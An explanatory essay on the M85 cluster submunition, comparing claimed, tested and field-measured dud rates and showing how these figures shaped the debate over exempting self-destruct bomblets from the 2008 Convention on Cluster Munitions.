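# The M85 cluster submunition: its dud rates and the case against relying on technical fixes for weapons

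## The M85 and the case for a self-destruct fuze

The M85 is a cluster submunition, one of the dozens of small explosive charges that a single artillery shell scatters over a target. Israel Military Industries (IMI), then a state-owned arms maker, gave it a backup fuze meant to destroy it if it fails to explode on landing. IMI and several of its customers said that fewer than 1 in 100 failed. That claim made the M85 the main example in a debate, at its height in 2007 and 2008, about whether better engineering could make cluster munitions acceptable. King, Dullum and Østern's field study *M85* (2007) then put the failure rate in Lebanon at around 10%, and the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions made no exception for the weapon. Campaigners now cite this history in debates about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action.

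### Cluster munitions and their duds

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and releases smaller charges, called submunitions or bomblets, over a wide area. Armies have used them since the Second World War, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2014), the US Department of Defense still regarded them as a military necessity. One shell covers ground that would otherwise take many aimed shots, so an army needs fewer guns and exposes fewer people. During the Cold War, the United States built a family of bomblets that could pierce armour and throw fragments, to stop Soviet tank forces that outnumbered NATO's. The Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 2* (2007), the background chapter of a Senate committee's report on a bill to ban cluster munitions, cites an estimate by Israel Military Industries (IMI) that such bomblets were four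 to eight times as efficient against these targets as ordinary high-explosive shells.

Bomblets that fail to explode, called duds, lie on the surface or just under it and act much like landmines, though nobody chose where to put them. They are small enough for a child to pick up. People gather them for scrap metal, and farmers return to fields with duds in them because they depend on the land. According to figures from the campaign group Human Rights Watch, cited in the same Senate report, duds from the 1991 Gulf War had caused 1,600 civilian deaths and 2,500 injuries in Iraq and Kuwait by February 2003.

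All ammunition sometimes fails, but a cluster munition can leave many duds because it carries many charges. In *Notice of Re-release* (2025), the aid and mine-clearance organisation Norwegian People's Aid compares two versions of the same American missile, one with a single warhead and one with 950 bomblets. If 10% of both warheads and bomblets fail, 500 missiles of the first kind leave 50 duds, while 500 of the second leave 47,500.

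Three American bomblets, the M42, M46 and M77, had especially bad reputations. All three relied on a mechanical impact fuze alone, so a soft landing in mud, snow or thick vegetation could leave them unexploded. A report to the US Congress, which the Australian committee also used, gave failure rates for the M77 of between 2% and 23%. A launcher fires salvoes of twelve rockets, each carrying 644 M77s, so one salvo could leave between 154 and 1,777 duds. King and colleagues note that manufacturers and armies commonly claimed failure rates of 2% to 6% for bomblets of this generation, while clearance teams reported 10% to 30% and sometimes more.

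### Two routes to detonation

IMI developed the M85 to deal with the failures of those three types. It weighs 292 grams, measures 42 millimetres across and contains 44 grams of explosive. A standard 155 mm shell holds 63 of them. A longer-range version holds 49 because a drag-reducing unit takes up some of the space.

A time fuze opens the shell some 400 to 600 metres above the ground. The bomblets spin outwards, and a ribbon unfurls from each one, slowing it and turning it nose down. Spin and the drag of the ribbon together arm the fuze, meaning that they bring its parts into the position from which it can fire. From then on the bomblet has two ways to explode:

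- On impact, a striker falls onto a detonator, which sets off the main charge.
- If that fails, a slow-burning delay, already alight since the fuze armed in the air, should set off the same detonator. It burns for 15 seconds, which normally means 5 to 7 seconds after landing.

The self-destruct delay starts only when the fuze arms. A bomblet that never arms therefore has no working backup and ends up on the ground as an unarmed dud. Unarmed duds matter a great deal for the dud-rate statistics.

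By 2007, at least 22 countries stockpiled similar bomblets with some form of self-destruct mechanism. IMI had licensed production of all or part of the M85 system to several of them, including Britain, Germany and Romania. According to Human Rights Watch, experts described the M85 as among the most reliable and sophisticated submunitions.

### The argument for a technical fix

A bomblet with a single fuze becomes a dud if that fuze fails, and duds kill civilians after a war ends. The M85's self-destruct fuze was meant to prevent this by giving the bomblet a second way to detonate. Engineers could test the design by firing thousands of bomblets at a range and counting the duds. They found dud rates of around 1% or 2%, compared with rates as high as 23% for the M77. A government that accepted those figures could argue that replacing its old bomblets with M85s would save most of the people whom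 duds would otherwise kill.

Giving up the M85 would not necessarily have reduced the harm, because an army might go on using the older bomblets in its depots or turn to heavier explosives. Adam Ingram, Britain's armed forces minister, made the second point in a parliamentary answer about British cluster bombs in Iraq, saying that without them British forces would have needed "more powerful and more destructive munitions" (Hansard, 2004). After the 2006 war in Lebanon, Israeli defence officials blamed the duds there largely on old American stocks and said that Israel had begun to switch to the M85, Ynetnews reported. Armies also had a selfish reason to want fewer duds, because their own soldiers have to cross the ground they have shelled.

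The weapon's critics accepted much of this. King and colleagues judged that IMI had designed the M85 carefully and built it to a high standard from good materials. Norwegian People's Aid, which has long campaigned against cluster munitions, still calls self-destruct bomblets "a serious effort" to solve the problem.

IMI put the argument to the Australian committee in February 2007. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 5* (2007), IMI asked that the law distinguish between types of cluster munition and treat new ones with very low failure rates as legitimate weapons. The committee agreed that the bill's definition was too broad, but it gave most weight to evidence from Australia's own Department of Defence about a different weapon, with perhaps two to ten guided submunitions that each search for a vehicle. The committee welcomed self-destruct mechanisms for ordinary bomblets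 but noted "conflicting information" about how well they worked.

A British Ministry of Defence spokesperson reportedly said that the country's M85 shell "leaves no unexploded sub-munitions". In December 2006 the ministry planned to withdraw what it called "dumb" cluster munitions by the middle of the next decade (UK Ministry of Defence, *Further memorandum from the Ministry of Defence*, 2007). In March 2007 the defence secretary, Des Browne, stopped their use immediately but kept the types with self-destruct mechanisms (VOA, *Britain to Ban 'Dumb' Cluster Bombs*). The Foreign Office later explained that the British M85 was not "dumb" "because of its self-destruct mechanism" (UK Parliament, *Select Committee on Foreign Affairs Minutes of Evidence*), so the classification depended on whether the bomblet had the device, regardless of its measured failure rate.

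Norway and Germany preferred a numerical limit on duds. In July 2004 Norway told a meeting of experts under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) that it would accept no more than 1% duds from any bomblet, in any climate or terrain. Germany proposed its own 1% limit to the same forum in May 2007, but counted only some of the duds. Both positions, and much of the British one, depended on the results of firing the weapon and counting the duds.

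### What the test firings showed

British officials used different failure rates for the M85 at the same time. In April 2003 Ingram gave the M85 shell a "proven maximum" failure rate of 2%, against 5% to 10% for the M77 bomblets in British rockets (Hansard, 2003). In June he said that acceptance tests on the latest purchase had confirmed the 2% maximum, in line with tests from 1994 (Hansard, 2003). Yet the ministry later told the campaign group Landmine Action that British commanders in Iraq that spring had assumed a rate of 0.74%. The same figure appears in ministry correspondence as the result of "acceptance proof" firings.

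The choice of dud rate mattered in practice because the ministry told Landmine Action that it considered the risk from unexploded munitions when judging proportionality, meaning whether the expected harm to civilians was excessive for the military gain. *UXO and proportionality assessments* (Moyes, 2007) sets out the ministry's explanations, which deal with air-dropped bombs. British artillery fired 102,802 M85 bomblets in Iraq in 2003. A planner would expect about 760 duds from them at a rate of 0.74%, and about 2,060 at 2%.

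In the autumn of 2005 the Norwegian Army hosted firings of British M85 stocks, and 2.3% of the bomblets failed. The ministry released that figure in March 2006 after a freedom of information request. Tests of Norway's own M85 stocks had produced a failure rate of 2.04%. The ministry responded by combining the 2.3% with the older 0.74% and quoting 1.9% overall. King and colleagues criticise this because it pools quite different sets of tests. By April 2007 Ingram was giving an average of about 2% across all test and acceptance firings over the life of the shell, in an answer that Battle Updates (2007) reprinted. That average was nearly three times the figure that commanders had used in Iraq.

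The 2.04% figure was awkward for Norway. The government had long believed that its cluster munitions met the 1% limit, and its 53,000 cluster shells, of two types, made up 40% of its artillery ammunition. The defence minister ordered new test firings, which took place at Hjerkinn, a firing range in the mountains, from mid-September to early October 2006. They were the largest tests of cluster munitions Norway had ever carried out.

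Gunners fired 192 shells with 49 M85 bomblets each, 9,408 in all, at distances of 17 and 21 kilometres. The target was a gently sloping field of sand and gravel, 400 metres by 600, where acoustic and optical sensors logged the time and place of every detonation. The crews used two sizes of propellant charge. The larger one gives the shell more speed and more spin, and an annex to *M85* lists the results for each:

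| Propellant charge | Muzzle velocity | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 modules | 636 m/s | 6,272 | 58 | 0.92% |
| 5 modules | 791 m/s | 3,136 | 46 | 1.47% |
| Total | | 9,408 | 104 | 1.11% |

These are good results, with a dud rate roughly half that of the earlier Norwegian tests and only just over the national limit. However, the tests took place on hard, open ground, where few bomblets needed the backup fuze. The overall dud rate also partly reflects the mix of charges, since two thirds of the bomblets were fired with the lower charge. An even split would have given about 1.2%. Norway extended its existing moratorium on cluster munitions, including the M85.

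### Failure rate and hazardous dud rate

All the percentages so far are failure rates, which count duds of every kind as a share of the bomblets released. IMI gave the Australian committee a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06%, which counts only armed duds, on the theory that a bomblet whose fuze never armed is safe. Germany's 1% limit used the same measure under the name "dangerous dud rate".

King and colleagues show the difference between the failure rate and the hazardous dud rate with an invented test. An army fires 5,000 bomblets and finds 350 duds, of which 35 are armed. The failure rate is 7%, but the hazardous dud rate, which counts only the armed duds, is 0.7%. The second figure would pass a 1% limit, even though it leaves out the other 315 duds, which are still in the field.

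The ratio in that example is close to the one at Hjerkinn, where 9 of the 104 duds were armed. Those firings gave a failure rate of 1.11% and a hazardous dud rate of just under 0.1%. In its letter to the committee, IMI compared its own figure of 0.06% with United Nations figures of 20% to 40% for the American M42, M46 and M77. The United Nations figures appear to be failure rates, which count all duds, so the comparison makes the M85 look several hundred times better when much of the gap comes from the change of measure.

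Unarmed duds can still explode. The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, the state's military research institute, had expected to prove them harmless. It put unarmed duds from the 2006 firings through rough treatment, including up to 30 minutes in a cement mixer, to simulate careless handling and transport. Of 93 unarmed M85 duds that went into the mixer, 18 exploded. A mixer is harsher than a farmer's hands or the back of a truck, so this 19% rate is not an estimate of the risk from a single encounter. *"Dangerous dud rate" is misleading*, a paper by Norwegian People's Aid, argues from this evidence that every dud should count.

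### What it would take to prove 0.06%

Even if we accept the maker's measure despite that objection, measuring a rate of 0.06% takes a lot of firing, because it means one armed dud in about 1,700 bomblets, or one for every 34 of the longer-range shells.

Suppose that each bomblet has the same probability *p* of becoming an armed dud, independently of the others. The chance that *n* bomblets in a row produce none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By the usual standard of 95% confidence, a tester may claim that the true rate is below *p* only if a result this good would turn up no more than 5% of the time when the rate was actually *p*. With no failures at all, the condition is

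(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, or *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

For *p* = 1% this gives 299 bomblets, which is seven shells of 49. For *p* = 0.06% it gives 4,992, or 102 shells, without a single armed dud among them. Each failure pushes the requirement up, because the tester must then add the probabilities of one failure, two failures and so on to the left-hand side. King and colleagues give these sample sizes:

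| Claim | No failures | 1 failure | 2 failures | 3 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 773 |
| Below 0.06% | 4,992 | 7,905 | 10,491 | 12,921 |

A trial of 1,000 bomblets cannot support the 0.06% claim, whatever its outcome. A trial of 10,000 can support it only if there is no more than one armed dud.

IMI told the Australian committee that it tested its munitions with computer simulation, advanced ballistics techniques and firings at a proving ground. King and colleagues object that a figure as low as 0.06% needs far more detail about the tests behind it, and that most manufacturers and governments do not publish such data. The obvious public check is the Norwegian firings at Hjerkinn, which left nine armed duds from 9,408 bomblets. This result does not refute IMI's figure, since a true rate of 0.06% would produce nine or more armed duds in a trial of that size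 about one time in eight. It does not support the figure either, because a tester who found nine failures would need a sample of about 26,000 to show a rate that low at 95% confidence. The Hjerkinn result shows, at the same confidence level, only that the hazardous dud rate is below about 0.17%.

The Hjerkinn firings also do not show that the ordinary failure rate is below its 1% limit. Taken together, they support only a rate below 1.3%. Even the lower charge, which had a failure rate of 0.92%, supports only a rate below 1.2%, because 58 duds in 6,272 bomblets is too close to 1% to rule out a true rate above the limit.

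All these calculations slightly overstate how much the tests show, because they treat every bomblet as an independent trial. The 49 bomblets in one shell share a propellant charge, a rate of spin and an opening height, so a problem that affects one may affect the others. The 9,408 bomblets at Hjerkinn came from 192 shells, fired from one type of gun onto one field of gravel.

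## Did the tests predict what happened in Lebanon?

British artillery used the M85 in southern Iraq in 2003, before Norway tested it at Hjerkinn. The few people who looked at the ground after the strikes saw more duds than the army had expected. Knut Furunes, a Norwegian bomb disposal specialist who worked there under British command, told King and colleagues that there were normally two or three duds per shell and sometimes four. With 49 bomblets in a shell, that is a failure rate of 4% to 8%. If that rate held for all 102,802 bomblets fired, they left between 4,000 and 8,000 duds. British commanders had assumed a rate of 0.74%, which would have left about 760.

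Furunes gave this account from memory four years later, and nobody had recorded the clearance work systematically. Human Rights Watch found M85 duds in several parts of Basra in 2003 but could not calculate a dud rate. In one neighbourhood, a mechanic came home after a strike and found three in the yard. British teams cleared two, and the third was still there at the end of May.

The promise of few duds may also have changed how the British used the weapon. Colonel Gil Baldwin of the Queen's Dragoon Guards told Human Rights Watch that there was "less of a reluctance to use them because of the increased reliability". Human Rights Watch's *Coalition Conduct in the Ground War* draws on that interview for its judgement that the new technology "lulled the British into taking less care". One officer's remark is weak evidence for a claim about an army, and Baldwin also said that British gunners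 fired only where an observer or a drone could confirm that no civilians were present. The worry is still reasonable, because commanders who expect one dud from every three shells will accept targets they would refuse if they expected three duds from every shell.

### The survey in southern Lebanon

Israel fired M85s into southern Lebanon during its 34-day war with Hezbollah in the summer of 2006. They were a small part of the perhaps four million bomblets it fired, most of which were American M42s, M46s and M77s. By January 2008 clearance teams had destroyed 6,892 M85 duds, about 5% of all the duds they had found, according to Human Rights Watch's *Israel and Cluster Munitions*. That count includes two weapons, because Israel also used a nearly identical bomblet with the same body but no self-destruct fuze.

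Anyone who wanted a failure rate therefore had to tell the M85 from its twin and then find out how many M85s had landed in a given place. Israel released no firing data. King and colleagues began with 107 locations where clearance organisations had reported one type or the other. They confirmed 19 as M85 sites and 11 as sites of the twin, left the rest undetermined, and analysed six of the M85 sites in detail. At four of those six, a specially trained team from Norwegian People's Aid cleared the surface and then searched the soil with detectors to a depth of 20 centimetres, photographing each dud and recording its position.

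The researchers estimated the number of bomblets fired by counting shells. An M85 shell sheds large parts when it opens. The empty casing flies on and digs a distinct crater, the base drops among the bomblets or behind them, and the aluminium plate that pushed them out lands ahead. Four bases in and around a field mean at most four shells, and every base found at the M85 sites belonged to the 49-bomblet version. The researchers gave no dud rate for sites where earlier clearance had disturbed too much of this evidence.

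Three sites had enough evidence for a firm figure:

| Site | Shells that opened normally | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBU 804, near Aytarun | at most 4 | 196 | 19 | at least 9.7% |
| CBU 805, near Aytarun | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.6% |
| CBU 601 Alpha, Bafliyah | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |
| Total | 8 | 392 | 42 | 10.7% |

These rates depend on several judgement calls, most of which lowered them. The rate for the first site is based on four shells, but the fourth had probably opened over neighbouring land, and with three shells the rate would be 12.9%. The count there also excludes three duds that Lebanese soldiers said they had destroyed, because nobody could confirm the positions, but includes one that had exploded and killed a goat. At the second site, one of the 17 duds may have come from another shell that hit the ground unopened. Without that dud, the rate is 10.9%.

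If each bomblet is an independent trial, 42 duds in 392 give a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 14% for the dud rate. Eight shells would have left four or five duds at the Hjerkinn rate of 1.11%, and nine at 2.3%, the worst published test result.

That interval is too narrow, because bomblets from the same shell are not fully independent. If the correlation between bomblets in one shell were 0.05, for example, the 392 bomblets would provide about as much information as 115 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 5% to 16%. Its lower end would still be more than twice the worst test result.

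Evidence from the other three sites also suggests a failure rate above 1%, but less precisely. At one, at least 20 duds lay within an area of 50 by 50 metres. At a 1% failure rate, about 40 shells would have had to land there to leave that many, and there was no sign of such a heavy strike. At Blida, a clearance team removed 26 duds in two days. It would have taken more than 50 shells to leave that many at a 1% rate. At the last site, the team found six duds and signs of no more than two shells, but there were conflicting accounts of what others had already removed.

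### How rarely the tests used the backup

The sensors at Hjerkinn could distinguish ordinary detonations from self-destructs. Of the 9,408 bomblets, 95 never armed. Of the 9,313 that did, 9,278 exploded without the self-destruct mechanism, nearly all of them when they hit the gravel, although one or two per shell typically went off in the air. The mechanism worked on 26 of the remaining 35 bomblets and failed on 9.

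Without the self-destruct fuze as a backup, the trial would have left 26 more duds, and the failure rate would have been 1.38% instead of 1.11%. The low failure rate was almost entirely due to the ordinary impact fuze landing on hard ground. The trial tested the self-destruct fuze on a sample of 35 submunitions.

Twenty-six successes in 35 trials is a rate of 74%, but with so few trials the true rate could be from about 57% to 88%. Earlier Norwegian tests had put it at 70% to 80%. In a letter quoted by Human Rights Watch, British officials cited manufacturer's trials in which 97% of armed bomblets had a working backup.

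The 97% and the 74% may both be right, because the first is a share of all armed bomblets and the second is a share of those whose impact fuze had already failed. The two would match if the fuzes failed independently, but the M85's fuzes share a detonator, so a dead detonator disables both. Nine dead detonators among 9,313 armed bomblets, or about one in a thousand, would account for every backup failure at Hjerkinn even if every delay had burned properly. King and colleagues found duds in which the delay had burned but the bomblet had not exploded. The likely reasons they give include a faulty detonator, a delay that went out early, and a detonator that fired without setting off the main charge.

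The two fuzes also share an arming sequence, and each step can typically fail in three to five ways. King and colleagues count at least 20 possible causes of failure before either fuze can work. For example, the bomblets sit nose to tail in the shell, and as they spin out, one can lever against the next and jam its fuze. Bomblets can also collide, lose their ribbons or be hit by fragments from a neighbour that explodes too early.

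A short formula shows how the parts combine. Let *u* be the share of bomblets that never arm, *f* the share of armed bomblets that fail on impact, and *b* the share of those in which the backup fails too. Then

failure rate = *u* + (1 − *u*) × *f* × *b*.

At Hjerkinn, *u* was 1.0%, *f* was 0.38% and *b* was 26%. The table below keeps *u* and *b* at those values and changes only *f*, as softer ground would. The 5% and 20% rows are hypothetical.

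| Armed bomblets that fail on impact | Failure rate without backup | Failure rate with backup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (Hjerkinn) | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| 5% (illustrative) | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| 20% (illustrative) | 20.8% | 6.1% |

The backup prevents far more duds on soft ground than on hard ground, which is the best argument for having one. Even so, a type of bomblet that nearly meets a 1% limit on gravel would have a dud rate of about 6% in the last case.

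This calculation's weak point is its assumption that *b* stays at 26%, which thirty-five trials on gravel cannot establish. Mud cushions the landing but doesn't affect the detonator, so the backup might be able to fix a larger share of the failures on soft ground. But Leon Springer, a US Army fuze specialist, has warned that burning delays are notoriously sensitive to age and environment.

Norway had tried to make its tests more realistic. In 1999 it planted spruce trees on the range, recorded no bomblets caught in them, and concluded that vegetation did not affect the failure rate. In Lebanon, large numbers of bomblets caught in olive trees, whose foliage is quite different. Testing in a wider range of conditions would mean digging duds out of mud, snow and undergrowth after every firing, which is slow and dangerous.

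### Armed and unarmed duds in Lebanon

Soft ground cannot fully explain the dud rate in Lebanon, because the three sites with reliable figures were mostly hard or stony. About half the duds there from shells that had opened normally were armed, so the 10% dud rate splits into roughly 5% armed and 5% unarmed. In the Hjerkinn test, 0.1% were armed duds and 1.0% were unarmed duds. Unarmed duds were therefore about five times as common in Lebanon as in the test, and armed duds about fifty times as common.

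Excessive spin may explain some of the unarmed submunitions. In the Norwegian firings, the dud rate rose when a shell was spinning faster than about 160 revolutions per second as it opened. King and colleagues did not know which propellant charges Israel had used, but they estimate 185 to 195 revolutions per second for a high charge and more than 200 for the largest, which some Israeli guns could fire and the Norwegian guns could not.

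The armed duds are harder to explain, and nobody has shown why so many backups failed. The bomblets in Lebanon dated from 1990 and were six or seven years older than the Norwegian ones. According to *M85: An Analysis of Reliability*, this probably mattered little in well-kept ammunition, although burning delays age faster than other parts.

An armed dud rate of 5% is about 80 times IMI's figure of 0.06%. It is also hard to reconcile with the 97% figure for the backup. If the backup worked in 97% of armed bomblets, at most 3% could be armed duds, even if every impact fuze failed.

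Before the war in Lebanon began, British officials had data that cast doubt on the 0.06% figure for armed duds. The acceptance firings behind their 0.74% figure used 2,940 bomblets and left 22 duds, six of them armed. If the true rate of armed duds were 0.06%, a sample of that size would contain six or more only about one time in a hundred.

A hazardous dud rate would exclude unarmed duds, which were half of those in Lebanon. The cement-mixer trial is the best evidence against excluding them, because 32 of the 133 unarmed duds tested (24%) exploded. That total covers both the M85 and the other type of bomblet in Norway's stockpile, which did worse than the M85; 14 of its 40 unarmed duds exploded.

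The backup also makes clearance harder. Clearance teams can often make armed duds of the older American types safe by hand, but the M85's mechanism prevents this. In April 2007 a buried M85 dud killed a woman working in her garden in the village of Aynata. Clearance teams had already removed at least 17 from the surface of the gardens and olive groves around it.

### How far to trust the 10%

The researchers could survey only reported strikes, and people reported strikes because they had found duds. A shell whose bomblets all exploded would not have been surveyed. King and colleagues acknowledge this bias in a footnote, and its effect can be estimated.

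If the true failure rate were 1.11%, 58% of shells would leave no duds. The rest would average 1.3 duds each, so counting only those shells would give an apparent failure rate of 2.6%. If the chance of a shell being reported also rose in proportion to its number of duds, the apparent rate would be 3.1%. Neither figure is close to 10%. At a true rate of 10%, fewer than one shell in a hundred would leave no duds, so the bias from missing those shells would almost vanish.

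This reasoning again depends on bomblets failing independently of one another. If a few bad shells produced most of the duds and many others produced none, the survey could have included the bad ones and missed the rest. The UN-run coordination centre assigned sites for full clearance according to the danger their location posed to civilians, without regard to the number of duds, which makes this bias somewhat less likely.

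In one much lower published estimate, the Mines Advisory Group, a British clearance organisation, put the failure rate at a site in Kfar Seer at 1.5% to 3%. But it had made only a brief visit and recommended a full search "where undoubtedly more items would be found", so its figure is better read as a minimum.

Other estimates fall between that and the study's. Chris Clark, who ran the UN coordination centre, said in April 2007 that the M85 failed 5% to 10% of the time and that his teams commonly found at least three duds from a shell, according to Human Rights Watch's *The Impact of Israel's Use of Cluster Munitions in Lebanon*. The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, where Dullum worked, also thought 5% to 10% likely. Østern quotes its caution that the true rate could be higher or lower in *Basing Policy Responses on Field Realities*. The establishment saw little support for a rate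 as low as 1%.

There is strong evidence that M85s failed at these sites several times as often as they did in tests. The evidence is much weaker on whether the failure rate across Lebanon was 6%, 10% or 14%, because it comes from only eight shells and King and colleagues did not set out to find an average for all M85s fired into the country.

Some of the study's methods lowered its figure. It excluded shells that hit the ground unopened or opened far too low, because those failures reveal little about the bomblet itself, but the distinction makes no difference to the people who live there. At Bafliyah, three such shells left 43 duds, and counting them would raise the rate for the whole site from 12.2% to 25%. Conditions also favored the weapon. Professional crews fired well-stored ammunition in good weather from home territory, without facing enemy artillery fire. The study predicts worse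 results with older stocks, less disciplined troops and softer ground.

Østern was a campaigner as well as a researcher, and co-chaired the steering committee of the coalition that sought a ban. Her co-authors were a former British Army bomb disposal officer and the chief scientist of a military research institute. The report sets out its count site by site, so a critic can redo the sums. In *M85 study revisited*, a 2025 presentation, Østern stands by the figure of around 10% and argues that armies and manufacturers never measure failure rates in combat, which leaves the job to clearance organisations.

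### The comparison with older bomblets, and Israel's response

The M85 performed better in Lebanon than the bomblets it was meant to replace. Clark put the average failure rate for all types at 25%. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Report of the Expert Meeting* (2007), King told a meeting of experts in April 2007 that self-destruct fuzes had failed significantly less often than the older types, and that fitting them was "beneficial" but not a solution.

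The study he and his colleagues published that December was more careful. They confirmed that the M85 had performed better than the American bomblets but could not determine how much the backup had contributed, because the M85 was also newer and better made. The nearly identical bomblet without a self-destruct fuze allows a closer comparison. Clark reported that it commonly failed 15% of the time, compared with his figure of 5% to 10% for the M85. These are a clearance chief's working estimates, and the two fuzes differed in other ways, but they suggest that the backup prevented between a third and two thirds of the duds.

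IMI did not answer when King and colleagues asked it for the twin's correct name. The closest thing to an official Israeli figure came from Major Dorit Tuval, an Israeli army lawyer, in July 2007, five months before the study appeared. She disputed the UN's figure of 25% and told Human Rights Watch that the rate was "less than 10 percent as far as I know". Her figure covered all types together, and she gave none for the M85 alone. Human Rights Watch's *Flooding South Lebanon* records that on 24 December 2007 the army issued a short statement on its second internal inquiry into its use of cluster munitions, which cleared its forces of breaking the laws of war.

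Israeli reservists told Human Rights Watch that they had been trained to disregard the manufacturer's claimed 5% failure rate for the American M77 and to assume 15% instead.

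## Could a treaty allow cluster munitions that pass a failure-rate limit?

Governments were arguing over exemptions for weapons like the M85 a year before King and colleagues published their results from Lebanon. The argument started in the CCW, where any one member can block a new rule. In September 2006 Chris Clark took a break from clearance work in Lebanon to show CCW delegates slides of unexploded bomblets in village centres, trees and homes. Borrie (2009), a UN researcher who attended many of the talks, writes in *Unacceptable Harm*, a history of the treaty, that until then even the half-dozen or so states that wanted a new agreement had mostly been thinking of more reliable bomblets and a ban on using them in populated areas. After Clark's presentation, some of them began to doubt that this would be enough.

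The CCW's review conference that November agreed only to continue discussions. Under terms Britain had worked out with China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States, experts would examine existing law and the "factors affecting" the reliability of cluster munitions. On the second-to-last day, Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced that Norway would host talks outside the CCW on banning cluster munitions with "unacceptable humanitarian consequences". These talks became known as the Oslo Process.

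In February 2007, 49 governments met in Oslo, and 46 of them endorsed a declaration that promised a treaty by the end of 2008. The treaty would ban cluster munitions that "cause unacceptable harm to civilians", which left open whether the M85 would be banned. Germany had wanted the text to include a definition. Campaigners had also been divided, but both sides could accept the declaration's wording. Human Rights Watch and Mines Action Canada preferred to campaign against "inaccurate and unreliable" cluster munitions, because more governments might support that, while Norwegian People's Aid and others wanted to ban all cluster munitions.

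### The exemptions and the reasons for them

Britain proposed the simplest exemption in an unofficial paper. The paper's draft treaty text would have banned only submunitions without a "fail-safe mechanism", so any bomblet with a self-destruct fuze would have stayed legal, whatever its failure rate.

Germany's draft for the CCW called for an immediate end to the use of cluster munitions that exceeded its 1% limit on armed duds. Germany had already announced in June 2006 that it would buy no new cluster munitions and would stop using two types that exceeded the limit. It was also planning to move to weapons whose submunitions find their own targets.

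Switzerland argued that its version of the M85 differed from the one Israel had fired, because Swiss engineers had modified it. King and colleagues replied that the changes were minor and would not affect most of the ways a bomblet can fail. In their view, a new part in the fuze would not stop two bomblets colliding in the air or a gun crew setting the shell to open too low.

Governments gave military and diplomatic reasons for exemptions. Japan and Poland repeatedly told the CCW that their stocks were important and legitimate. The British ambassador, John Duncan, argued the existing laws of war were adequate if armies followed them, and that new law would be "counterproductive and unnecessary". British ministers also wanted to keep the work in the CCW, where the largest users were members. When Norway announced its own talks, the head of the American delegation, Ronald Bettauer, said going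 outside the CCW was "not healthy" for the convention.

Exempting self-destruct bomblets would have made the treaty easier to join, and the treaty would still have covered most of the world's stocks. King and colleagues describe stocks of bomblets with self-destruct fuzes as very modest compared with stocks of those without. A treaty along British lines could therefore have banned the M42, M46 and M77, which left most of the duds in Lebanon, and been signed by more of the states that owned M85s.

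The argument is weaker for the largest users. Brazil, China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States stayed out of the Oslo Process. At the 2006 review conference, several of them had opposed any mandate specifically about cluster munitions. An exemption for the M85 alone seems unlikely to have brought them in.

### Who would check the number?

A treaty with a 1% limit would have to specify how to measure the failure rate. In the tests at Hjerkinn, the M85 would have met the limit with the smaller propellant charge but not with the larger one. If the treaty accepted an average, governments could choose which test results to include.

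Britain's overall failure rate of 1.9% combines a rate of 2.3% from tougher testing with 0.74% from easy acceptance tests, giving about three quarters of the weight to the worse result. A government that fired five bomblets in acceptance tests for every one in a tougher trial could have reported exactly 1.0% from the same two rates, without improving the weapon.

Inspectors could not easily check a weapon's failure rate themselves. A convincing trial uses up thousands of bomblets, more than many countries can spare. It would also have to cover wartime conditions, including high winds. In 2006 Norway suspended its firings for a day because wind noise prevented the sensors from detecting the explosions. Without common standards and outside scrutiny, each state would judge its own weapons. King and colleagues conclude that a limit would need international test standards, published data and an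 unusually thorough inspection system, which few governments or manufacturers would accept.

Data from combat would also come too late to settle whether a munition meets the limit, because a survey like the one in Lebanon can begin only after the duds are in the fields.

The German measure would have been even harder to check, because inspectors would have had to recover every dud and find out whether it was armed. It was also much looser. Only about one dud in ten at Hjerkinn was armed, and at that ratio a bomblet could fail about 10% of the time and still pass. King and colleagues thought some of the worst older types might pass.

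The 1% limit had no clear link to civilian harm. Richard Moyes of Landmine Action suspected that producers and armies had chosen it because it was the lowest rate they could reach in tests. Landmine Action's director, Simon Conway, told Canadian MPs that technical fixes were "very problematic" because the weapons "always work in pristine testing areas", according to a transcript on openparliament.ca.

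### How many duds is 1%?

If the roughly four million bomblets that Israel fired into southern Lebanon had met a 1% failure-rate limit in combat, they would have left about 40,000 duds. That is more than twice the roughly 18,000 that clearance teams removed from Kosovo after NATO's bombing in 1999. At the same failure rate, the cluster munitions fired in the 1991 Gulf War would have left around 200,000 duds.

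These figures show that a 1% rate would not make cluster munitions safe for the people who live where they land, but it would still greatly reduce the number of duds. At the 25% average that Clark estimated for Lebanon, four million bomblets would leave a million duds, and a real 1% rate would remove 96% of them. The case against the limit depends much more on whether any bomblet could meet it in combat. At the M85's rate of about 10%, the same four million bomblets would leave 400,000 duds.

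King and colleagues warn that an exemption could also make these weapons respectable and increase their use. If an army replaced bomblets that failed 25% of the time with ones that failed 10% of the time, it would leave just as many duds if it fired two and a half times as many bomblets. With a true 1% rate, it would have to fire 25 times as many. Nobody knows how armies would have responded, but this risk is much more serious at the failure rate found in Lebanon than at the one promised.

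A limit on duds also does nothing for people hit during an attack. Human Rights Watch's *Meeting the Challenge* treats this as a separate problem, because bomblets cover a wide area and hit soldiers and civilians alike. The proportion of harm from attacks and from duds varies by war. In southern Lebanon, where many civilians had fled before the heaviest strikes, duds killed 20 people and injured 195 between the ceasefire and September 2008. Worldwide in 2025, attacks caused 946 of the 1,063 recorded casualties and leftover bomblets caused 117, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the campaign's annual survey. Most of these casualties were in Ukraine, where the war was still going on and duds may injure people for years.

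### How much did the M85 study change minds?

Norwegian People's Aid's *Record clearance of cluster munitions achieved* (2025) calls the M85 study "pivotal in shaping the negotiations". Norwegian People's Aid published the study itself, and Norway's foreign ministry, which was leading the campaign for a ban, paid for the research. Both facts are reasons to look for other causes of the negotiations' outcome, though neither makes the study's dud count wrong.

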